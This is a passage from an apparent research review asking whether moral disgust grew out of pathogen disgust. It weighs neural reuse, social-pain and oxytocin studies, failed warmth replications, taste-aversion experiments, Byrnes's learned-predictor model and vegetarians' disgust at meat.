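People who have never seen a letter also use the word area when they read Braille, which is odd if the area took on reading because it was good at recognising visual shapes. Its connections to language areas may matter more than its visual abilities, or it may process shapes whether they come from the eyes or the fingers.

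### Neural reuse

Anderson (2010), in *Neural reuse*, makes the most general claim, that reuse should be normal throughout the brain because a new combination of existing circuits will often be easier to evolve than a new circuit. Anderson distinguishes a circuit's "working", the basic operation it performs, from its "uses", the tasks it contributes to. A circuit can gain a new use while its working stays the same.

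Anderson drew three predictions from this. A typical region should contribute to many kinds of task. Older regions should contribute to more of them, because they have been available for longer. And functions that evolved recently should rely on more widely scattered regions, because the useful parts are unlikely to be next to each other.

In 1,469 imaging experiments covering eleven kinds of task, from vision to mathematics, a typical region was active in nine of the eleven. Dividing the cortex into nearly 1,000 small regions gave the same pattern. Language, a recent function, used the most scattered regions. The evidence that older regions are active in more tasks is weaker. Regions nearer the back of the brain were active in more tasks (a correlation of 0.41), but position explained only about 17% of the variation. Treating those regions as older is also an assumption, which Anderson concedes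 is an oversimplification.

If a typical brain region is active in nine of eleven kinds of task, the chance that it is active in two kinds chosen at random is about 65%. So it is not very surprising that imaging studies find the same region active for wrongdoing and physical disgust. Any two individual experiments would overlap less than this, because Anderson pooled many experiments. But the calculation is still a good reason to put more weight on Gan's whole-brain disgust pattern than on a shared spot in the insula.

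### Where the theories disagree

The theories partly describe different processes, so someone could accept all three. Gould and Vrba were interested in traits that affect survival over many generations, Dehaene and Cohen in what education does to one person's brain, and Anderson mostly in how evolution assembles new abilities.

The two theories do disagree about what happens to the old function. Recycling suggests that a new skill retunes the tissue it takes over, possibly weakening the earlier function. Anderson thinks that circuits often keep their original functions, and that a new use may need little more than new connections. The evidence from reading is mixed. The word area becomes more selective for letters as people learn to read, which looks like retuning. But the six-year-olds kept their earlier responses, and late learners seem to have lost little, which fits Anderson's view better.

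### A checklist for claims of reuse

Together, the theories suggest four things to look for when someone claims that an old mechanism has a new use.

| | Question | Evidence from reading |
|---|---|---|
| Prior function | What did the mechanism do before? | In people who can't read, the word area responds to faces, tools and other objects |
| Traces | Does the new use have features that only the old function explains? | Learners confuse letters with their mirror images |
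| Limits | Does the old function restrict what the new use can be? | Scripts everywhere use similar basic shapes |
| Interference | Do the old and new uses get in each other's way? | A slightly weaker response to faces at the word area, mainly in people who learned as children |

There is good evidence that disgust had a function before it was applied to social norms. Newborns and rats reject bitter tastes, and many animals avoid infection, without having any norms. But disgust researchers have no equivalent of the illiterate adults in reading studies. Everyone grows up with norms, so nobody can compare people who have moral disgust with otherwise similar people who never had the chance to acquire it.

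The best substitute is probably to study people as they learn a particular norm. Children who take up a new sport, for example, have to learn what counts as cheating. Researchers could record the muscle beside the nose while children watch a certain foul, before they know the rule and again at the end of the season. If the muscle began to respond to the foul but not to equally unwelcome events, such as a missed shot, then disgust, or at least its expression, would have acquired a new trigger.

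The raised lip at unfair offers is the best candidate for a trace of disgust's original function, because it helps keep bad food out of the mouth but is no use against a bad deal. Mirror-image mistakes in writing are much better evidence of reuse, because children make them without being taught to and despite their teachers' efforts to stop them. Children could learn the grimace from parents who pull disgusted faces at bad behaviour. A more convincing trace would be something people can't easily see or copy, such as a disturbed stomach rhythm on hearing about a fraud. The studies of sacrilege make this seem unlikely, but it would be worth measuring because people don't always notice such disturbances.

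The results are hard to interpret as evidence of limits on what disgust can respond to. People's faces differ in response to impurity, unfairness and harm, as we'd expect if disgust could extend only to certain new objects. But when an impure act is also physically disgusting, disgust is only serving its original function. Unfair offers are a better test because they have nothing in common with rotten food except being unpleasant. If they do produce disgust, the limits must be rather loose. That would fit Kelly's view, but it would leave the co-opt thesis with fewer predictions that could fail.

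Table manners resemble reading more closely here, because in both cases culture did most of the adapting. Scripts changed to suit the visual system, and in Nichols's account, rules were more likely to last if they fit what people already found disgusting.

There is very little evidence about whether the two uses of disgust interfere with each other. A disgusted mood increased people's facial disgust at immoral pictures, so the two uses may interact, but a bad mood could have this effect even if they shared no circuits. A better test would be to study parents who have grown used to nappies. If moral disgust depends on the same response, these parents should also grimace less than other people at an unfair offer. If they grimace just as much, the expression may have become a separate habit, but reuse could still have happened at an earlier stage, since the six-year-olds learned to read without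 losing the responses they started with.

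## Social rejection, shame and warmth: have other innate systems gained new uses?

Disgust has built-in triggers, whereas reading has to be taught, so other innate systems may be a better guide to how disgust could have acquired new triggers. Researchers have proposed that the pain of rejection grew out of the pain of injury, shame out of disease avoidance, and bonds between mates out of parental care. Another proposal is that feeling physically warm makes other people seem kinder. If these proposals held up, they would show that such reuse is common, making it more plausible that moral disgust grew out of pathogen disgust. So far, none is as well supported as the reuse of visual cortex for reading. The pair-bonding proposal is the most promising, and the warmth proposal has mostly failed.

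The proposals also differ in what they say the old and new responses share. It could be a gene, a circuit of neurons, a representation (the particular pattern of brain activity that stands for something), or only a word. For example, English speakers say that both burns and insults hurt, and they could do so even if the brain handled the two in completely different ways.

### The pain of being left out

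Mammals depend on social bonds to survive, so losing one can be as dangerous as an injury. According to the theory of social pain, the alarm system for bodily injury therefore came to respond also to rejection. In *Does Rejection Hurt?*, Eisenberger, Lieberman and Williams (2003) tested this with Cyberball, a computer game in which players throw each other a virtual ball. As Scientific American reported, 13 college students played it in a brain scanner, believing that real people controlled the other players. At first the students could only watch. The other players then included them, but after about 40 throws began to ignore them without explanation.

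The anterior cingulate cortex, a region that is also active during physical pain, was more active when the others ignored the students than when they included them. The more distress a student reported, the more active this region was. Part of the right prefrontal cortex, which earlier research had linked to the control of physical pain, was more active in students who reported less distress. Eisenberger and colleagues concluded that social pain works like physical pain, "alerting us when we have sustained injury to our social connections", as quoted in The Psychologist.

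*Social rejection shares somatosensory representations with physical pain* (2011) made the stronger claim that rejection activates brain areas that process the physical sensation of pain, as well as those that process its unpleasantness. Its participants, who had recently gone through an unwanted break-up, showed this activation when they looked at a photograph of their former partner and thought about the rejection.

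### Painkillers for hurt feelings

If rejection uses the pain system, painkillers should make it hurt less. *Over-the-Counter Painkillers and Evolutionary Mismatch* describes research by DeWall and colleagues in which people took ordinary doses of acetaminophen (paracetamol) every day for three weeks. They reported less social pain in daily life, and rejection in the laboratory produced less activity in the anterior cingulate and anterior insula. *Social pain*, a review of treatments, reports that ratings of hurt feelings fell by 0.0081 points a day on the drug, or about 0.17 points over three weeks, and did not change on a placebo. All the acetaminophen trials in the review found some benefit.

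A drug trial, unlike a scan, can show that changing one thing changes another. But a trial supports the theory only if the drug acts specifically on pain, and acetaminophen seems to dull emotion much more widely. It reduces emotional arousal in general and makes difficult decisions less uncomfortable. Mischkowski, Crocker and Way (2019) found in *A Social Analgesic?* that it even reduces how much people share in someone else's happiness. So it might well dull the hurt of rejection without acting on anything specific to pain. A more informative trial would test whether acetaminophen reduces the hurt of rejection more than it reduces other unpleasant feelings, such as disappointment at losing a bet.

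### Why a shared region is weak evidence

Each small block of tissue that a brain scanner measures contains a very large number of neurons. In the dorsal (upper) part of the anterior cingulate, some neurons respond specifically to pain, while others respond to expected rewards or to how demanding a task will be. So when two experiences activate the same region, they may be activating different neurons.

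The region is also active during pleasant emotions and surprising events, and it is surprising when other players suddenly stop throwing you the ball. Anderson's survey of imaging experiments suggests that this problem is common.

Woo, Koban and colleagues (2014), in *Separate neural representations for physical pain and social rejection*, looked for finer patterns of brain activity. They scanned 60 people who had recently gone through an unwanted break-up. In some trials, participants saw a photograph of their former partner or of a friend. In others, they felt painful heat or harmless warmth on the forearm. The painful heat and the photograph of the former partner were about equally unpleasant.

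In a conventional analysis, pain and rejection again activated the same regions. Woo and colleagues then trained one statistical model to recognise the pattern of activity for pain and another to recognise the one for rejection. They tested both models on people whose scans they had left out of the training. The table shows how often each model was right, compared with 50% for guessing.

| | Painful heat or warmth? | Former partner or friend? |
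|---|---|---|
| Pain model | 92% | 59% |
| Rejection model | 59% | 80% |

Neither 59% result was reliably better than guessing. The results are hard to explain by something pain and rejection share, such as unpleasantness. If both models had detected unpleasantness, the pain model might have failed on rejection because rejection was milder. But the rejection model should then have done even better on painful heat than on photographs, and it did worse.

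This first test was somewhat biased towards finding a difference, because Woo and colleagues trained each model to tell one experience from all the others. The pain model, for example, learned to ignore anything that pain shared with rejection. In a fairer second test, they took one small area of the brain at a time and trained models only to tell painful heat from warmth, or the former partner from the friend. In the parts of the cingulate and insula that the theory of social pain relies on, a model trained on one task could not do the other. Models could do both tasks in a few areas outside the main pain system, including some involved in memory and in thinking about other people. Pain and rejection may therefore have something in common, but probably not the feeling of pain.

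Forty of the 60 participants came from the data behind the 2011 paper. Woo and colleagues, some of whom had worked on that paper, say they changed their interpretation because of the new method, not the 20 extra people.

Pattern analysis is better at ruling out a shared representation than at proving one. Two experiences that produce different patterns must differ in their underlying neural activity, but similar patterns could still come from different neurons, because the scanner blurs them together. The method can still find similarities. *Empathic pain evoked by sensory and emotional-communicative cues* reports a common pattern for two ways of seeing someone else in pain, and this pattern didn't respond to other upsetting pictures.

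Disgust has done better than social pain on this kind of test. The pattern that Gan and colleagues trained on disgusting pictures also responded to unfair offers, although it may partly have detected unpleasantness rather than disgust. Woo's design could help settle this. The same people would see vomit and neutral pictures, receive unfair and fair offers, and recall something that made them angry. If a model trained only on the pictures detected the unfair offers but not the anger, unpleasantness would be an unlikely explanation.

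### Fifty-three studies of Cyberball

Later research casts doubt even on the original finding about the anterior cingulate. Mwilambwe-Tshilobo and Spreng (2021), in *Social exclusion reliably engages the default network*, combined 53 Cyberball studies with 1,817 participants. They found no reliable activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate, even in the 20 studies whose participants reported more distress after exclusion. Fourteen studies had reported activity there, but six of these gave coordinates outside the region. Four others gave coordinates inside it but called it something else.

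Exclusion did reliably activate a lower part of the anterior cingulate and several areas in the default network, which is active when people think about themselves or about what others are thinking. This makes sense, since a player whom the others ignore will probably wonder why. Exclusion also activated part of the posterior insula. This gives the theory some support, because that area helps process bodily sensations. But Woo's results suggest that pain and rejection produce different patterns there too.

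Supporters can reply that Cyberball is too mild. According to Mwilambwe-Tshilobo and Spreng, one earlier meta-analysis found activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate, with less in Cyberball than in other rejection tasks. However, it searched only the anterior cingulate, and two meta-analyses without this restriction found no reliable activity in the dorsal part. Some researchers still accept the original finding. *Adolescent empathy predicts reduced neural responses to social rejection in adulthood*, for example, lists the dorsal anterior cingulate among the regions that rejection reliably engages.

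It is also unclear how much of the brain's response to Cyberball is due to exclusion. In *Reassessing the Neural Correlates of Social Exclusion*, the brain areas that responded to exclusion were also active, but less so, when people merely watched the game.

Rejection and pain may still affect each other. *The influence of social signals on the self-experience of pain* describes three imaging studies in which people rated painful stimulation as more intense after other players had excluded them from a game. A shared alarm system for rejection and pain would explain this, but so would stress or a bad mood.

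The evidence for a shared representation is therefore poor, and the evidence for a shared circuit is uncertain. People use the same words for social rejection and physical pain, but less often than the theory might suggest. When Woo's participants described how they felt on seeing their former partner, only 10% of their negative emotion words were about pain, while 40% were about sadness and 23% about anger.

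### Is shame disgust with oneself?

Terrizzi and Shook (2020) propose in *On the Origin of Shame* that people feel shame when they see themselves as a source of contamination. On this view, the disease-avoidance system behind disgust also came to regulate social behaviour. An ashamed person hides from others, much as a disgusted person avoids something filthy. Guilt, by contrast, concerns an act and makes people want to apologise.

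In the first study, 195 students completed questionnaires. Those who were more easily disgusted were more prone to shame (a correlation of 0.31 after controlling for guilt and negative mood) but not to guilt (0.06). Fear of contamination showed the same pattern.

The details fit the hypothesis less well. Disgust was related to wanting to withdraw after doing something wrong (0.40), but a general tendency to avoid unpleasant things could explain this. Disgust was not related to thinking of oneself as a bad person (−0.01), although that relationship should be at least as strong if shame is disgust with oneself. Students who reported more disgust at wrongs such as shoplifting were also more prone to guilt (0.35), but not reliably more prone to shame (0.13).

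The second study tested whether triggering disgust would cause shame. While 175 students did a word-recognition task, words such as "diarrhea" flashed on the screen for 17 milliseconds, too briefly to notice. Other students saw unpleasant words such as "useless", or neutral ones. On average, the disgusting words did not increase shame. Among easily disgusted students, they produced more shame than the unpleasant words did, but not reliably more than the neutral ones. This result could easily be due to chance, because it appeared in only one subgroup and against only one of the two comparison groups.

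Terrizzi and Shook also mention that shame and disgust both activate the anterior cingulate and the insula, but early research on social pain relied on the same weak kind of evidence. They rightly call their results preliminary. The questionnaires show at most that two personality traits tend to go together, and can't show that the emotions share a circuit.

An experiment by Giner-Sorolla and Espinosa, which Terrizzi and Shook describe, suggests a simpler connection between disgust and shame. People in Britain and Spain felt more shame than guilt after seeing pictures of disgusted faces, and more guilt than shame after seeing angry ones. Shame may simply be how people respond when they disgust others, and need not be a form of disgust itself. This would fit the view that a disgusted face shows disapproval.

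### Voles without the oxytocin receptor

All mammals nurse their young, but only a few form lasting bonds with their mates. One explanation is that pair bonding reuses circuits that first evolved for parental care. The prairie vole, a small North American rodent, is the standard animal for studying this because it forms lasting pair bonds and its close relative the meadow vole does not. Researchers can compare the two species, but they have no similar comparison for moral disgust.

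Much of the evidence involves oxytocin, a hormone that triggers the release of milk. Stimulating the neurons that produce it makes even virgin female mice gather up pups as mothers do. Oxytocin also promotes bonding in prairie voles. *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis* reports that females given oxytocin in the brain came to prefer their partner to a stranger, and that blocking oxytocin with a drug prevented this. Females with extra oxytocin receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, were more affectionate towards their partners and took more care of unfamiliar pups. This is the best evidence for reuse, because one change in one brain region affected both behaviours.

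*Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles* (Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) therefore reported a surprising result. The team bred voles with no working receptor, disabling the gene in three different ways, and confirmed that oxytocin receptors were absent from the animals' brains. After a week with a partner, these voles huddled with it much as normal voles did. They were also hostile to strangers of the opposite sex, although this was not statistically clear in males with one of the mutations.

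The voles were attentive parents too. Some mothers raised pups to weaning, whereas mice without the receptor lose all their pups because they can't release milk. But the mothers had fewer surviving pups than normal voles, and those pups weighed less.

Berendzen and colleagues offer two main explanations for the conflict with earlier research. The drugs in earlier experiments may also have acted on other receptors. Or voles that lack the oxytocin receptor from conception may develop another way to bond, which an adult that suddenly loses oxytocin signalling has no time to do. This other way may involve the receptor for vasopressin, a related hormone, because oxytocin can activate that receptor too.

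The receptor still seems to affect how bonds begin. *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding* (Long, Hoglen and colleagues, 2026) reports that voles without it take longer to prefer their partner. The researchers recorded activity in the nucleus accumbens in groups of 8 to 11 voles. On first meeting a male, females without the receptor spent less time with him than normal females did, and their brains responded less when they sniffed him. Males without it were friendlier to new females than normal males were. But once females had bonded, those with and without the receptor responded to their partners in much the same way.

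These experiments show that neither pair bonding nor parental care strictly needs this gene. They provide much less evidence about whether the two share a circuit, because a circuit can keep working after it loses one of its chemical signals. To test this, researchers could identify the neurons active when an adult vole cares for pups, then silence them while it gets to know a mate. If it failed to bond but still mated and recognised other voles normally, that would be strong evidence of reuse, and better than anyone has for disgust. Researchers can't run the same test on moral disgust because other animals have no moral norms and neurons can't be silenced in people.

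### Warm cups and warm people

People describe kind people as warm, and in 2008 Williams and Bargh reported that physical warmth can affect this judgment. Their 41 participants briefly held a cup of hot or iced coffee and then rated an imaginary person. Those who had held the hot cup rated the person as warmer. Bargh later argued that the brain is hardwired to connect the two kinds of warmth, citing among other evidence a scanning study in which the insula was active both when people held something warm and when they exchanged messages with their families. But this, too, is only evidence that the two involve a shared brain region.

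The original result was only just significant, and it hasn't replicated well. *Physical and social warmth* (Koppang, Harem and colleagues, 2024) describes two attempts by Chabris and colleagues to replicate it, with 128 and 177 participants. The correlations between physical warmth and the ratings were −0.03 and 0.02. Lynott and colleagues also failed three times to replicate a related experiment with hot and cold therapeutic pads.

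Koppang and colleagues tested 127 students in California and Norway and found no overall effect of holding hot tea instead of iced water. They wondered whether the original study had become so well known that participants now guess its purpose, so they told about half the students about it beforehand, but this made no reliable difference. Their study could have missed a small effect, but together with the results from Chabris and colleagues, it makes an effect as large as the one originally reported very unlikely.

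Other evidence for a connection is less direct. In one study that Koppang and colleagues cite, 235 people rated themselves as more agreeable on days when they felt physically warmer. A good mood could explain both. Schilder, IJzerman and Denissen (2014), in *Physical Warmth and Perceptual Focus*, replicated their own laboratory's finding that warmth makes people pay more attention to how things relate to each other. This effect on perception doesn't show that warmth makes other people seem kinder.

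The failed replications remove the best-known reason to believe that body temperature and affection share a circuit, though they don't rule one out, since a hot drink may be too brief or trivial to affect it. The remaining evidence is that people use the word "warm" to describe kindness. Children could learn that connection from being held, as the metaphor account suggests, or simply from hearing adults call kind people warm.

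## From nausea to an idea: how a learned predictor can attach disgust to concepts

If people do feel disgust at wrongdoing, we still need to explain how a reaction to rot and bad tastes could attach to an idea such as betrayal. Nobody is born with that idea, so genes can't have connected it to nausea directly. Research on learning suggests a possible mechanism. A brain can learn to predict one of its built-in reactions from whatever else is in mind at the time, and the prediction can then trigger the reaction on its own. There is very good evidence that something like this happens with flavours, but much less for abstract ideas.

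### Learning from a bad meal

An animal that falls ill after eating a new food will often avoid that food's flavour from then on. Psychologists call this conditioned taste aversion. A single illness can be enough to cause it, even if the illness begins several hours after the meal.

In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling showed that rats connect illness with only some of what came before it. Their rats drank sweetened water while each lick set off a light and a noise. Some then became ill, and others received an electric shock. The rats that had been ill later avoided the sweet taste but not the light and noise, while the shocked rats did the opposite.

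This bias is a problem for the view that moral disgust is a learned form of nausea, because a reaction that attached only to tastes could never spread to cheating. Humans seem less restricted than rats, since reading *The Jungle* can put someone off steak, though this example still involves a food.

Rats also come to gape at a food that has made them nauseous. Part of the circuit for rejecting food lies in the brainstem, where cells called CGRP neurons carry signals of sickness. *Ingestion-activated CGRP neurons control learning but not satiety* reports that mice need these cells to learn about tastes. Switching the cells off also made mice drink more of a bitter quinine solution, but didn't change how much liquid food they drank. The same cells therefore seem to contribute to both the innate rejection of bitterness and learning from sickness.

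In *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025) investigated how the brain links a flavour with sickness that comes much later. Mice drank sweetened grape Kool-Aid, and half an hour later the researchers made them ill with lithium chloride. Two days later, mice that had first tasted the drink on the day they became ill strongly avoided it. Mice that had drunk it safely on four earlier days still preferred it to water.

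The team recorded individual neurons in the central amygdala, which receives signals from the CGRP neurons. The new flavour activated 34% of the recorded neurons, compared with 11% for water. Almost all of the flavour-activated neurons became less active once the mice stopped drinking, and the sickness signal bridged the delay by reactivating them. In mice without CGRP neurons, sickness no longer preferentially reactivated these neurons, and the mice learned less well. Stimulating the CGRP neurons half an hour after the drink produced an aversion without any drug.

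The experiment measured how much the mice drank, so it shows that they learned to avoid the flavour but not that it disgusted them. Zimmerman and colleagues also leave open how well sickness can be linked to one new flavour among several. But they show how a built-in signal can change the brain's response to something no longer there.

### Why genes can't point to an idea

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has proposed a more general account of how innate reactions attach to learned ideas. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala, and makes up more than 90% of the human brain. Byrnes thinks it starts with no knowledge of the world and learns all its concepts within a lifetime. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus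 and brainstem, contains circuits that genes specify in detail, such as the one that contracts the right muscles for vomiting. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes places the drives underlying disgust in the steering subsystem, but doesn't expect each innate circuit to match one English word for an emotion.

Genes can connect an innate detector to an innate reaction. In mice, for example, a brainstem circuit detects an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a diving bird, and makes the animal run. But genes can't connect a reaction to concepts like debt or popularity this way, because it's impossible to predict which neurons in the cortex will come to represent them.

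Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* illustrates it with an acquaintance, Rita, whose remark about politics implies that she thinks you are stupid. You had to learn about Rita, politics and her language to understand the insult, yet Byrnes thinks the reaction it sets off is innate. Disgust at hypocrisy would pose the same problem.

*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) offers some anatomical support for the two subsystems. In recent atlases of the mouse brain, deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety of neuron types, while the cortex mostly repeats the same types. Chen and Macosko argue that evolution expanded learning by copying similar units, and added drives by creating specialised cells. In rodents, stimulating particular groups of these cells can produce thirst,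 itch or nausea. This evidence fits Byrnes's division, but it doesn't show that the cortex starts without concepts, because similar cells could have different innate connections.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers doubts that all concepts are learned from scratch. In *Innateness in Mind*, he cites evidence that nine-month-old babies expect people who speak the same language to be friendly with each other, and are surprised when speakers of different languages are friendly. He infers that people have an innate system for identifying social groups. If so, genes might be able to connect disgust to outsiders fairly directly, although Carruthers doesn't suggest this. Disgust at fraud and tax evasion would still need a different explanation.

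### Byrnes's learned predictor

Byrnes's solution to the symbol grounding problem starts with innate detectors, which respond to rough signs such as the taste or smell of rotten food. These detectors make mistakes; one for dangerous spiders, for example, will also respond to centipedes and may miss a spider that sits still.

Alongside the detectors, the brain has what Byrnes calls short-term predictors. Each learns to anticipate one innate reaction from what the person is currently seeing and thinking. The predictor's output is compared with the reaction that actually occurs, and the predictor adjusts its connections to reduce the error. Genes therefore only have to specify which reaction to predict. The predictor learns from experience which ideas predict that reaction, and it doesn't need to understand them.

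The prediction can also trigger the reaction, which Byrnes calls "defer-to-predictor mode". This is why people can shudder when told there is a spider behind them, before they see or feel it.

Without some control over learning, the predictor would pick up many useless associations. Byrnes gives the example of someone daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears. If the brain connected the fright to whatever was in mind, the person might become afraid of Taylor Swift. Byrnes suggests that the spider detector first forces attention onto the spider, so the predictor learns about the spider instead. The steering subsystem can also change how fast a predictor learns, or stop it from learning. Byrnes thinks this could explain why goslings learn what their mother looks like 13 to 16 hours after hatching and then stop updating, so that they will follow a boot if it is the first suitable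 thing they see.

In the online version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes calls the detectors and predictors "rock-solid". He is fairly confident about the control of attention and learning, but describes the circuits proposed for particular social drives as speculative and "oversimplified at best".

The mouse experiments offer some support for the idea of a learned predictor. They show a built-in signal changing how neurons in the amygdala respond to a flavour, and Byrnes thinks that many predictors are in or near the amygdala. But a short-term predictor works over fractions of a second, and the mice became ill half an hour after drinking. Reactivation of the brain's response to the flavour as the sickness begins could bridge this gap, though neither Byrnes nor Zimmerman's team makes this connection.

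But the experiments also raise doubts about how far the model extends to disgust at ideas. A predictor can learn only from the information it receives. If the human predictor for nausea receives mainly tastes and smells, as the one in rats seems to, it cannot learn to associate nausea with betrayal. Nobody has yet shown what information the human predictor receives.

### How an idea could acquire half the response

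A simple error-correcting learning rule shows how disgust might spread to an idea. Byrnes describes this kind of learning but doesn't commit to a particular formula.

Let *x*ᵢ be 1 if a cue is present and 0 if it is absent, and let *w*ᵢ be the weight the predictor gives that cue. The prediction *p* is the sum of *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ over all the cues. The actual disgust reaction is *s*, which runs from 0 to 1. After each occasion, the weights change as follows, where *a* is the learning rate:

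change in *w*ᵢ = *a*(*s* − *p*)*x*ᵢ

Suppose that on several occasions a child smells excrement while adults talk about someone defiling a shrine. The smell and the idea of defilement both start with a weight of 0. The child feels full disgust (*s* = 1) each time, and the learning rate is 0.3, an arbitrary value. Byrnes doesn't apply the model to defilement.

| Occasion | Prediction | Error | Weight of each cue afterwards |
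|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.420 |
| 3 | 0.840 | 0.160 | 0.468 |

After three occasions, the smell and the idea together predict disgust of 0.936. The idea alone now evokes 0.468, about half the full response, although an idea has no smell and cannot cause disease.

The idea gains weight easily in this example because the child had never encountered the smell before. If the smell already had a weight of 1, there would be no prediction error to learn from, and the idea's weight would stay at 0. Children have smelled plenty of excrement by the time they can understand defilement. The idea could still gain weight if it regularly came to mind just before the smell, since it would then give an earlier warning.

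The idea can also lose weight it has gained. Suppose that, after the three occasions in the table, the child alternates between smelling excrement without any talk of shrines, as usually happens in ordinary life, and smelling it with such talk. After ten rounds, the idea's weight falls to about 0.13, because the smell predicts disgust better than the idea does.

For this reason, moral disgust probably did not come only from offences that happened to be filthy, such as selling rotten meat. An idea keeps its weight only if something causes disgust when the idea is present without the filth.

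Safe experience also matters, which this simple rule can't explain. Mice that had drunk Kool-Aid four times without harm didn't learn to avoid it after becoming ill. Under the rule, harmless drinks would leave the flavour's weight at 0, so these mice should have learned as much from the illness as mice new to the flavour. The learning rate must therefore be higher for new things. Zimmerman and colleagues found a chemical signal in the amygdala that increased after new flavours but not after familiar ones, and this could be part of the reason. If human disgust works similarly, people should more easily learn to find a new offence disgusting than one they have known about for years.

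The model also allows parts of the disgust response to spread separately. Byrnes proposes different predictors for different reactions, so a grimace could attach to cheating while nausea did not. This would fit the evidence on unfair offers and sacrilege fairly well, but nobody seems to have looked carefully for nausea. None of the stomach-recording studies that Alladin and colleagues review used moral offences. The one study in their review that showed people immoral pictures tested ginger, an anti-nausea remedy, on 242 people. Ginger did not significantly change how disgusting they found the physically disgusting pictures.

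### Why learned disgust may be slow to fade

If the idea of defilement keeps coming to mind and nothing disgusting follows, its weight should fall, a process called extinction. With *s* = 0 and the same learning rate, the weight drops by 30% each time, from 0.468 to 0.328 after the first occasion, 0.229 after the second and 0.079 after the fifth.

Self-triggered reactions could slow this fading a lot. If the idea makes the child feel slightly disgusted, the predictor may treat that feeling as partial confirmation of its prediction. Suppose the reaction it receives as feedback is 80% as strong as the one it predicted, so *s* = 0.8*p*. The weight then falls by only 6% each time and is still 0.34 after five occasions. If the feedback fully matched the prediction, the disgust would never fade on its own.

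Something else then has to correct the predictor. In Byrnes's example of a small child afraid of strangers, an innate circuit eventually calms the child if the stranger stays and nothing bad happens, and the predictor then learns that the stranger is safe. Byrnes doesn't discuss this, but disgust may offer fewer chances for this kind of correction, because people rarely stay near a disgusting thing for long and an infection wouldn't show for hours or days anyway. Parents can't avoid nappies, however, and their disgust eventually weakens.

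Psychologists often report that learned disgust fades more slowly than learned fear. If fear triggers itself in the same way, as Byrnes thinks, self-triggering alone can't explain this difference. Either self-triggering would have to be stronger for disgust, or corrections would have to be rarer. Asking people to stay near a harmless but disgusting object for much longer than usual would help test the second explanation. If the rarity of corrections is the only difference, the disgust should eventually fade about as fast as fear does.

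Carruthers thinks extinction doesn't erase much. An animal that has stopped responding to a cue can start again immediately after a single reminder, without relearning the connection. During extinction, it seems to have learned only that the cue means nothing in that place or at that time.

The learning rule can reproduce part of this if the place counts as a cue. Suppose a therapist helps someone lose their disgust at an idea, always in the same room. The idea starts with a weight of 0.468 and the room with 0. Each time no disgust follows, both weights fall by the same amount, until the idea has a weight of 0.234 and the room has −0.234. The two weights cancel out in the room, so the person feels no disgust there, but half of the original disgust returns when they leave.

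In a discussion of the online essay, Byrnes allows that experience may erase the old connection or that another system may override it. The difference matters for norms because, if the old connection survives, a society could stop finding something disgusting for years and then quickly start again after one scandal.

### Vegetarians who come to find meat disgusting

Vegetarians are a good test of whether ideas can produce disgust, because many of them used to enjoy the food that now disgusts them. In 1997 Rozin, Markwith and Stoess surveyed 104 vegetarians. *The relationship between meat disgust and meat avoidance* (Becker, Kozmér and colleagues, 2022) reports that 53% of them agreed that they now avoided meat because it was disgusting, but only 14.4% said that disgust had been one of their original reasons. Rozin and colleagues attributed this to moralisation, in which people come to see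 a matter of taste as a matter of right and wrong.

People may misremember why they stopped eating meat, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. Fessler and colleagues concluded in 2003 that moral vegetarians' disgust at meat resulted from their moral beliefs rather than causing them.

Becker and colleagues studied 40 meat eaters who planned to take part in Veganuary, a campaign to eat no animal products in January. Only 11 avoided meat completely. Participants rated pictures of ordinary cooked meat before and afterwards, and disgust increased more among those who had cut down more on meat. The study was small and had no randomly chosen comparison group. Some participants may have eaten less meat because it had begun to disgust them.

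The predictor model offers an explanation these researchers don't consider. Suppose someone looks at a steak and pictures the animal's carcass. The image causes disgust, and over time the predictor learns to expect disgust at the sight of steak. A tasty meal teaches it the opposite. People who still eat meat have both experiences, so their disgust stays low. Once they stop, they may go on picturing carcasses, but they no longer have the enjoyable meals that counteracted the disgust.

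If this is right, people who give up meat for moral reasons should become more disgusted by it than people who give it up for their health, because they probably think more about dead animals. Becker and colleagues say many studies have found this difference. But moral vegetarians also have stronger beliefs about meat, and those beliefs could affect their feelings more directly, so the difference isn't decisive evidence.

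Occasionally people give up meat suddenly. Becker and colleagues quote a person who found the smell of bacon unpleasant one morning, bit into a bacon roll anyway and felt a piece of undercooked rind dangling from their mouth. The person heaved and stopped eating meat. This looks much more like a taste aversion than the result of moral reflection.

In *Disgust and distaste*, Becker and Lawrence tested whether vegetarians feel disgust at meat or just dislike its taste. They asked 252 people who rejected meat, most of them vegetarians, and 57 omnivores why they refused certain foods. The University of Exeter's *Vegetarians’ disgust at eating meat match feelings on eating human flesh* quotes Becker as saying that vegetarians responded to meat the same way meat eaters responded to the idea of eating faeces. Vegetarians responded very differently to vegetables they disliked. This is the best evidence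 that a change in beliefs can lead to something close to core disgust, although it relies on self-reports.

But meat is an unusually easy case. It rots and can carry disease, so people may be born ready to find it disgusting. In an experiment that Becker and colleagues describe, pairing pictures of meat with disgusting pictures made people less willing to eat meat. The same method didn't work for vegetables or drinks. Byrnes's model can accommodate this, because a comment under *The short-term predictor* suggests that a predictor could start with some useful connections already in place. Presumably no such connections exist for fraud. A vegetarian's disgust at bacon therefore shows that ideas can help attach disgust to a food, but not that disgust can attach to an act that involves nothing edible.

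### What a grimace can teach

Other people's reactions could trigger disgust when no filth is present. Kelly thinks people catch disgust from each other's facial expressions, and Byrnes's model suggests how this might work.

Byrnes's own example is a smile. People learn from their own experience that smiling goes with pleasure. When they see someone else smile, the idea of pleasure comes to mind and produces a weak, brief version of the reaction. Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation and is less sure of it than of the basic predictor.

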